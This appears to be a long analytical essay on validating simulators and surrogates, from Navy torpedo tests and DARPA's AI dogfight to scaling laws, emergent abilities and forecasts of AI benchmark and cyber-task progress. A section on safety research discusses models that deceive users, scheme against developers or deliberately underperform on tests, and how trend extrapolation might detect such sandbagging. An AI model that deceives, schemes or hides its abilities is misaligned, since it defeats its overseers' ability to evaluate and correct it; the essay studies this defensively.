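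The Navy has a strong incentive to fill these gaps. If it can validate the simulator for full use, the next major software version, APB 6, will need only about half the live tests planned for APB 5. But Miller's advice is stricter than a general approval. In Miller's data, the simulated runs covered two software versions and the sea runs only APB 5, so good agreement could at best justify using the simulator for APB 5. Using it for APB 6 means extrapolating to a torpedo that may respond differently to the simulator's imperfect model of the ocean. The remaining live tests would have to show whether simulated results still match those at sea.

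Even the live shots use surrogates. An exercise torpedo stands in for one with a warhead, as it did for the Mark 14, with damaging results, although the Navy has also sunk a destroyer with a Mk 48 carrying a live warhead. The decoys in the trials stand in for an enemy's, and the Navy did not expect better emulators of modern decoys to be available for tests until fiscal 2028. Until then, a simulator that matches the sea trials perfectly could still mispredict how the torpedo would perform against an enemy submarine.

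Some systems cannot be given a complete live test. McGinnity describes one, an infrared jammer that protects helicopters from missiles. Testers cannot fire live missiles at a crewed helicopter, so they combine results from several facilities, starting each test from the same conditions. One facility includes the missile's real seeker, and an outdoor range supplies real flight conditions. Although each part may be real in at least one test, testers have to assume that the parts would behave the same way together.

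McGinnity calls extrapolation beyond the validated conditions dangerous and says testers who lack data should collect more, not use the simulation, or state clearly which results have too little support. Werner, then DOT&E's chief scientist, is more optimistic in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (2023), arguing that a few live tests can support predictions far outside their range if well-established physical laws connect the tests to the predictions. NASA, for instance, measures small aircraft models in a wind tunnel and scales the results up to the full aircraft with a computer model of airflow. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in the 1990s and now assesses its nuclear weapons with simulations that it checks against old tests and current experiments.

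Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much of the outcome follows from known laws. Physicists understand fairly well how sound travels through water of known temperature and depth. No comparable law predicts when a submarine captain will release a decoy or how new software will classify an echo, so McGinnity's caution is more appropriate for these parts of a torpedo engagement.

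### An AI pilot goes from simulator to aircraft

In August 2020, an AI program fought a human pilot in simulated F-16s in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The program, built by Heron Systems, won all five fights, according to DARPA (2020). The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

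If the five fights were independent, the 95 percent interval for the program's chance of beating Banger runs from 48 to 100 percent. More fights in the same simulator would have narrowed the interval, but the larger problem was that simulated wins might not carry over to real combat. The program had perfect information, as C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) points out. In a real aircraft, sensors measure an opponent's position with error and may lose track of him. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) adds that the organisers could only partly give Banger the same information, so the contest was also somewhat unequal.

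DARPA's people were cautious about the result. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for the agency, said that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". The programme manager, quoted by The Next Web (2020), warned that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the AI might have come to rely on a digital artefact. This danger is greater for an AI than for a human pilot, because an AI that practises in a simulator keeps whatever wins there. If the software lets an aircraft turn slightly too tightly at one speed, the AI may learn to fight at that speed, and its best tactic may fail in the air. A human pilot brings habits from real flight, which are less likely to depend on an error in the simulator.

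DARPA then planned to test its algorithms, and how much pilots trusted them, on real aircraft, according to DefenceTalk's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*. DARPA used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it and it could imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A ready to take over.

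DARPA said its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The simulator version was therefore far from ready to fly, but the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how wrong the simulation was. A changed line might correct the program's model of the aerodynamics, add a safety limit or connect the program to a new sensor, and DARPA did not publish a breakdown. It also did not publish who won the dogfights, so there is no public score from the air to compare with the 5 to 0 result in the simulator. The flights show that AI programs could control a real fighter at close quarters within safety rules, but not how much of the simulated advantage carried over to real flight.

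### Stand-ins for uncrewed aircraft and vehicles

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its crewed fighters. Long before any of these existed, developers began testing software for them on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet made by General Atomics. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 in flight. The Air Force has also been modifying F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so that software can fly them while a pilot aboard supervises. Two prototypes of the new aircraft, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Developers can now fly the same software on a stand-in and on a prototype, which would make a calibration pair.

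Findings about the software interface transfer best. If the new aircraft accepts the same commands in the same format, a trial with an MQ-20 tests the messages, the radio link and the pilot's display almost directly. Findings about crew workload transfer partly. A pilot who cannot fly a fighter and direct one MQ-20 at the same time will probably struggle with a newer aircraft too, but workload also depends on how often the pilot has to intervene, which may change with the aircraft's sensors and speed.

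The stand-in's radar signature, however, depends on its own shape and materials, and its range depends on its own engine, fuel and weight. If an MQ-20 reaches a target undetected, that is no evidence that a YFQ-44A would. Testers also cannot learn from an old airframe what a new one will cost to build or how often it will break down.

Reliability is hard to predict even from early tests of the right hardware. The National Research Council's panel reports that the launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile averaged 482 hours between serious failures in one laboratory test, but only 32 in the operational test, where troops handled it as they normally would. An earlier laboratory test had given only 63 hours, so handling may not explain the whole drop, but the best laboratory figure was still 15 times the operational one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a more recent case,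 an infrared sensor pod for Navy fighters that averaged 4 hours between failures, and 12 after two software updates, when the Navy needed 40. Many of the problems appeared only in the later stages of testing.

The Army similarly used stand-ins for its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, rode in modified Bradley fighting vehicles while remotely controlling converted M113 armoured carriers. The M113s could not show how the planned vehicle would move or how often it would break down, but the soldiers could still learn how hard it is to steer one vehicle while riding in another. The Army also refined the vehicle's requirements in computer simulations at its Maneuver Battle Lab. *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's methods.

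At the lab, soldiers first work out tactics in simulated battles against human opponents. The staff then script these tactics, and a computer repeats the battle enough times for statistical analysis. This avoids a problem the lab had in 2012 while testing a new weapon sight, when the opposing players learned to move more slowly, which made the runs harder to compare. But scripted opponents can't adapt, and a new weapon's success depends partly on how opponents adapt to it. Willis and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that combat simulations often get trends right but magnitudes wrong, which may be good enough for choosing between two designs.

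The Army halted the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025, partly because of its cost. It could not have determined from the converted carriers or the simulations whether the vehicle was worth its price, because that depended on what the real one would cost and how long it would survive.

### Recording the prediction before the test

Werner wants the Pentagon to treat simulation and live testing as a cycle of "predict, live test, refine". Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, explains how to begin. Testers spread simulator runs across the whole range of conditions, rather than repeating a few, and fit a much simpler formula to the results. The formula predicts the result for any condition in the range, with a margin of uncertainty. It can also reveal implausible behaviour in the simulator before any live testing. Miller stresses, however, that validation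 always requires live data.

McGinnity recommends this approach for the Weapons Analysis Facility in particular. The testers use the formula to calculate an interval in which the result of each planned live shot should fall. They then fire the shots, note which results fall outside their intervals, and look for a pattern. If most of those results come from shallow water, the engineers know to correct that part of the simulated ocean. The same live shots can therefore be used to improve the simulator, provided that they are used to test it first.

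Engineers should record a simulator's predictions before the live test because they can adjust a simulator until it matches results they already have. Suppose they record a 90 percent prediction interval for each of ten live shots before firing. If the simulator is right, the probability that at least nine shots fall inside their intervals is 74 percent. If it is wrong and each interval has only a 50 percent chance of containing its shot, the probability is 1 percent. Getting nine or more inside is therefore strong evidence for the simulator, since it is about 70 times as likely if the simulator is right as if it is wrong in this way. If the engineers instead saw the ten results first and adjusted the simulator until nine of them fit, the match would be little evidence, because with enough adjustable settings they could make either simulator fit.

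The simulator is still worth adjusting, since a corrected one should usually predict better, but its next test has to use shots that played no part in the correction. Recording predictions doesn't help if the intervals are so wide that any result would fit. A series of successes is evidence only for the conditions and software version tested.

In its March 2026 report, DOT&E asked for continuous validation of simulations, with rigorous statistical comparison of their predictions with the results of physical tests. American missile defence is still far from meeting that standard. It has no accredited model of Patriot for system-level testing, and nobody has validated the models of debris from interceptions. The Missile Defense Agency found its analysis of recent real engagements highly valuable for improving software and planning tests. Patriot batteries have defended Ukraine against Russian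 attacks, but DOT&E does not have access to the Army's data on how well they performed.

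## Predicting a large AI model from small training runs

AI developers can also record a prediction before the test, because they can train many small models before they commit to a large one. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat with different settings, so developers try out their methods on models that need a thousandth of the compute or less. These small models are surrogates for the large one, and developers use a formula called a scaling law to predict its results from theirs. Scaling laws work well for loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, but the skills people want to use or fear are much harder to predict.

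### The formula

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is about 0.7 when q is 50 percent and 2.3 when q is 10 percent. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

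Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law as

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ.

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and d is the number of tokens in the training data. ε is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. ζ and ι describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and η and κ describe how it falls as the data grows. Researchers estimate all five constants from small runs.

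Suppose that ι and κ are both 0.3. Doubling the parameters then shrinks the second term by 19 percent but leaves the third unchanged, so a developer has to increase the data too. Training compute, c, is roughly 6pd. If the developer always divides it between parameters and data in the best way, the formula reduces to

L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι + κ)).

With both exponents at 0.3, the loss above ε is proportional to c^(−0.15), so using ten times the compute reduces it by 29 percent. This relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and developers extend that line from the small runs to the large one.

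### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known early forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which was a frontier model in March 2023 but has long since been surpassed. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI recorded both forecasts before GPT-4 finished training.

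OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solved them too rarely to give a measurable success rate. Its predictions for the rest were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The forecast therefore worked for problems that the small models could sometimes solve, which is weak evidence that it would work for skills they lack altogether.

GPT-4 went against the trend from smaller models on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, someone takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and a 10 percent chance of losing $20, and loses. The model has to say whether the bet was worth taking. The right answer is yes, because the bet is worth $7 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so it can easily learn to judge a bet by its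 result. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, in two steps. Meta first trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly. This second fit also included older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so supplied data points further up the curve.

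The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest small run, and did only slightly better than Meta had forecast. This is an impressive extrapolation, but Meta showed it for only one benchmark. The second step also assumed that Llama 2, which had different training data, followed the same curve.

Meta also used the small runs to choose the model's size, which required less accuracy. The runs implied that the best model for the compute budget would have 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. At larger budgets, modest departures from the best size changed the loss little. As with the advice that carriers should strike first, the decision could therefore be right even if the estimate was somewhat wrong.

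### Why a predictable loss need not give a predictable skill

A model could learn long multiplication without any visible change in its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a particular skill may affect very little of that text. If one token in 10,000 depends on long multiplication, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero, the average falls by only 0.0003.

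Even the loss on the task itself may not determine the score. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 20 percent and the most likely wrong option 15 percent, while a larger model gives them 30 and 35 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 1.2 instead of 1.6, but it chooses the wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability given to wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict.

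Tasks with many steps cause a different problem: the overall score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even when the model's skill at each step improves evenly. If a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds at each independently with probability s, it completes the whole task with probability s¹⁰. At 50 percent per step, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70 percent, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, about 35 percent.

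### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that extrapolating from small models could not predict such abilities. On arithmetic such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until it used about 10²³.

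In another case, models had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at this even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. But PaLM, a much larger Google model, beat chance without the design changes they had proposed. The smaller models' failure was therefore a poor upper bound on what the same kind of model could do.

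*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that researchers' choice of metric causes the jumps. A test that counts a sum as right only if every digit is right works like the ten-step task. When the three gave credit for partly correct answers instead, models improved gradually, Quanta Magazine reports.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct.

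Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, gave a stronger reply. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On four of these (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, they also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This measure can change smoothly, but it stayed flat until the loss reached about the same value.

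Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at picking the right answer. With four options, a model that assigns 100 percent probability to a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither is better than chance at picking the right answer, and the second scores better only because it is less overconfident.

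Some jumps also have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of calculation inside it. Changing the metric cannot make a model with too few layers solve the task. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine jumps could exist. Their explanation is convincing for long answers that must be exactly right, but it does not easily explain the results of Du and colleagues.

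For dangerous skills, the jump matters whichever side is right. If a cyberattack needs ten steps and fails unless all of them succeed, the harsh metric, which counts only complete successes, is the relevant one. Evaluators who ran 100 complete attacks with a 50 percent chance of success at each step would usually see no attack succeed. They could wrongly conclude that the danger was remote, even though two equal improvements, reaching 90 percent per step, would raise the success rate for complete attacks to 35 percent.

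If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators can get an earlier warning by measuring each step. They still have to use those results to estimate the chance of completing the whole attack, which depends on elicitation. A model that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time has a 3 percent chance of completing all ten. If it can notice a failure and retry once, its success rate per step rises to 91 percent and its chance of completing all ten rises to 39 percent. If Wei and colleagues are right, performance on some steps may stay at chance and then improve abruptly, so measuring those steps in small models gives no warning.

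### How often the trends hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how common predictable trends are across 46 tasks from an earlier study. For 18 tasks (39 percent), the relationship between the score and a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, was close to a straight line. On the others, performance fell as models grew, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

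Small, seemingly harmless changes in set-up also altered the trends and even the ranking of models. On the CommonsenseQA question set, scores rose steadily as loss fell in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices. In a different comparison, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on a second collection when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code.

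Some of the irregular results may reflect poor measurement. One task showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a clearer trend in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could help.

Predictions have improved somewhat since then. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of earlier training runs to predict how a new run would continue. On 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true future loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also reports that measures other than the loss predicted one model's later ARC Challenge scores much more closely than the loss did.

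Hu and colleagues' network needs the scores from the first 20 percent of a run, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to start one. It put competing runs in the right order in only 76.6 percent of comparisons. The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. This is a concern for outsiders, who usually cannot train small copies of a company's next model and have to rely on trends across released models.

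### Equal loss and equal skill

The most useful regularity is that models of different sizes trained on the same text have about the same task scores when they have the same loss. Du and colleagues found this on all 12 sets of tasks when they compared checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. A small model trained for longer could therefore stand in for a larger one trained for less time.

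Loss comes close to meeting Prentice's condition, because once an evaluator knows a model's loss, knowing which model it came from adds almost nothing to the estimate of skill. According to Lourie and colleagues in 2026, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that this relationship holds even when the model's size, design, training settings and way of dividing text into tokens change. Hu and colleagues suspect the relationship is not exact, because two models can have the same average loss but make their errors on different tokens.

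The condition fails when the data change, which happens often. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement mainly to greater scale and to better, more varied data. In an older example, Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better despite using less compute. They could not isolate the cause but suggest that better data may have contributed.

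Two models trained on the same data should have similar skills if they both reach a loss of 2.0, but we can't use this to predict what those skills will be until someone has trained a model to a loss that low.

### The effort needed to find the law

Lourie and colleagues (2026) asked why researchers had found scaling laws so unreliable in small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws' predictions on models with up to 268 million. For each size they tried many configurations, meaning combinations of settings such as how far each training step changes the parameters. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no law. The law was still unclear with 16, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256.

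Small models need extensive tuning because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of configurations came within a fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If a researcher tries 4 random configurations on the smallest model, the chance that none is close to the best is 0.921⁴, or 72 percent. With 64 configurations, it is about half a percent. Without enough tuning, the result depends on luck in choosing configurations as well as on how good the model can be.

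Small runs take a manageable amount of compute. A single run with a billion parameters takes as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or about 65,000 with 4 million. But a law that is accurate near the data can still predict poorly far from it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs per size. The curves matched where there were data but diverged beyond that range, because the estimates of ε varied widely.

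Suppose, for example, that small runs cover a hundredfold range of compute, and that the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0 across it. A law with ε at 2.0 and one with ε at 1.5 can both match the two ends, and they differ by only about 0.02 in the middle. For a large model trained with 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run, the first law gives a loss of 2.25 and the second 2.04. If a skill appeared at a loss of 2.2, the first law would imply that the large model lacks it and the second that the model has it.

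The same uncertainty affected a comparison of two model designs. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own ε, one seemed likely to overtake the other at sizes larger than they had tested. When they assumed the same ε for both, it never did. They preferred the design that was better near the sizes they had tested and easier to tune, and advised against choosing a model only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 shows that a long extrapolation of the loss can work, but not how often it will.

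### Training after pretraining

All these methods predict what a model can do at the end of pretraining, but developers then train it further. They may show it examples of instructions and good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts. The scaling law's only inputs are the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data. It therefore predicts the same loss for two copies of a pretrained model that receive different further training, even if only one can complete the ten-step task.

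Extra training can have a large effect. Wei and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that, after training on human feedback, did better in human ratings than much larger models without it. The effect can also depend on the model's size. In one experiment they describe, training on instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so whether the training helped depended on the method as much as on size.

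Meta found the opposite pattern when it added mathematical training data at the end of pretraining. Llama 3's scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 24.0 and 6.4 percent in the version with 8 billion parameters but barely changed in the one with 405 billion, which apparently did not need the extra data. In both examples, an experiment on a small model would have given a misleading estimate of the training's effect on a large one.

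OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining. For such models, a forecast from pretraining covered much of their capability. More recent reasoning models depend more on later stages, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) traces their multi-step abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning and to search while answering. To predict such a model, a developer also needs calibration pairs of small and large models that have both gone through the later training.

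### Can small models be enough for safety research?

If some skills appear only in large models, some dangerous behaviour may too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier systems and gave this as a major reason it exists. The argument has merit, though the company has a commercial interest in it. Researchers cannot test whether a model would carry out a deception if it cannot plan one, and it is hard to test a method for supervising deceptive models on a model too weak to get around it. Wei and colleagues also warn that some risks, such as inadvertent deception, might exist only in future models.

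Trends in bad behaviour can also mislead. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common falsehoods. But on a multiple-choice version of the same test, the largest model in another family did much better than chance, although the smaller ones did not. A researcher with only small models could have overestimated the problem in the first case and missed the improvement in the second.

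The essay *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that weaker models may remain necessary for safety research, although studying today's models is probably less valuable than studying the models people worry about. Some experiments need a trustworthy model, for example to test whether a detector can tell it from a copy that researchers have trained to misbehave. Developers may be unable to make very capable models that they are sure are not scheming against them, so the best trustworthy model might be no more capable than current ones.

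The essay also predicts that the computing needed for large experiments will push research towards small models. Suppose an AI researcher uses 1,000 units of computing to design an experiment that takes 1,000,000 units to run. If ten times as much design work yields an equally informative experiment on a smaller model that needs a hundredth of the computing to run, the total falls from 1,001,000 units to 20,000. This calculation assumes that the small experiment is equally informative, which is the point in dispute.

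A small model's usefulness as a stand-in depends on what researchers want to learn. They can use a small model that deceives its users to study how the deception works and try to stop it, but the absence of deception in a small model does not rule it out in a larger one. A remedy that works in the small model also needs testing in the large one, because the effects of instruction training and extra mathematical data both changed with model size.

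One proposal in the essay is to extend the scaling trend from smaller, trusted models to check whether a more capable model is deliberately doing badly on a test. A score far below the trend would be suspicious. But in the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, 28 of 46 tasks had no reliable trend to extend, so researchers would first have to show that the skill being tested normally improves predictably. Otherwise they could not tell whether a low score came from a model hiding its ability or from an ordinary irregularity in the trend.

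## Extrapolating from released AI models to the next ones

Outsiders can test the models an AI company has already released. If scores have risen steadily from one release to the next, outsiders can extend the trend to a model that nobody has built yet. The released models are the surrogates, and a curve through their scores links them to the target system. The surrogates are close to the target, since the latest released model may be only months older than the next one. But the trend also depends on what companies do in those months, such as buying more computers or finding a better training method.

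### From a release date to a benchmark score

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to combine about 100 public models from different companies in one forecast, instead of training new ones. Companies differ in how much skill they get from the same training compute, so no single curve relates compute to score for all their models. But a few underlying numbers describe a model's general capability, and scores depend on those numbers in much the same way for every family of models. Using results from simpler benchmarks, the method could accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which use tools over many steps to complete a task.

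This approach can forecast the capabilities of a new model family only after someone has tested that family on several benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) started from the release date instead, so that they could forecast the capabilities of models that nobody could test yet. The date is a proxy for what makes models more capable, since later models tend to have had larger training runs and better methods.

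Their forecast has two steps. The first predicts a general skill rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site uses the Elo system, familiar from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64 percent of the time. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score. If x is the release date, z the rating and y the share of tasks solved, then

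z = cx + d,

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))).

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to models that had the highest rating when they came out. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all the models, assuming that the best ones follow the same curve as the rest.

Suppose that ratings rise by 100 points a year and that each 100 points adds 1 to az + b. If a model solves 50 percent of the tasks, its successors solve 73 percent after one year, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three. An error of 7 percentage points in the score is therefore equivalent to about a year of progress near the top of the curve, but only a few months in the middle.

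For the back-test, they sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted the method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing the Arena rating with one computed from benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the Arena rating was available for nearly every frontier model.

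Some of these predictions covered only two months, while the real forecast extended nearly a year ahead. The back-test also used benchmarks made up mostly of questions, whereas the forecast was about agents. Success in the back-test was therefore only indirect evidence that the forecast would be right.

### The forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems), Cybench (hacking exercises), and RE-Bench (engineering tasks from AI research, where a score of 1 matches a human expert). For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran models in a simple program with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in their program but 62.2 percent in the best public one.

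| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Expected date of a 90% score, or expert level on RE-Bench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

*The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation.*

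Anthropic reported about 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. That is 6 points below the high-elicitation forecast and within the typical error of the back-test. This score can't be used to check the forecast of 54 percent because Anthropic used its own elicitation. Checking that forecast would require running the newer models in the same simple program.

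The benchmark turned out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty tests affect at least 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, and a perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score 84 percent, less than the forecast. This limit is not exact, because a solution can pass a faulty test if it happens to match what the test's author had in mind. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100 percent, but a score of 81 may mean that a model could already solve nearly every problem with a fair test. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the method predicted skill correctly.

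The RE-Bench forecast is hard to refute because its interval for reaching expert level spans nearly eight years. The Cybench forecast was probably too cautious, judging by how quickly models improved on another set of hacking tasks.

### A cyber trend that did not hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete without help. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

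In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government repeated when it announced the Institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. If the doubling time is D months, the length grows over m months by a factor of

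2^(m/D).

A doubling time of eight months multiplies the length of tasks a model can complete by 2.8 in one year and by 8 in two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factors are 5.9 and 34. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Extrapolating from that estimate gives 45 minutes a year later at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

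Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can show whether one unusual model is skewing the trend, which is a form of link error, but not whether the trend will continue.

AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models released close together are not enough to tell. Suppose both are at four times the value on the line. After an isolated jump, the best models a year later would still be at four times the line. If the doubling time had instead fallen to three months, they would be at about 11 times the line. AISI writes that its curve "is not a future prediction", so anyone who used it as one is responsible for the error.

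Both models also reached the limits of the test. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed the limit on computing. These results give a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do, but no upper bound, because neither model consistently failed any of the long tasks.

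AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a deliberately low limit so that it could still measure and compare them. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks, and thinks models would probably improve with even more. The trend therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could do with these models. It probably also understates how fast that capability is growing, because recent models benefit most from a higher limit.

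### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in California, does similar work for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its original 2025 paper, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. For each task, METR estimates how long a skilled person needs, usually by paying people to attempt it, and runs the model six times. It then fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the chance of success can be written as

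P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With k at 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. These are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

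The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the full series (3.6-fold growth a year), but 89 days counting only from 2024 (17-fold). In March METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80 percent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year. The choice of how much past data to use can therefore, by itself, change a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

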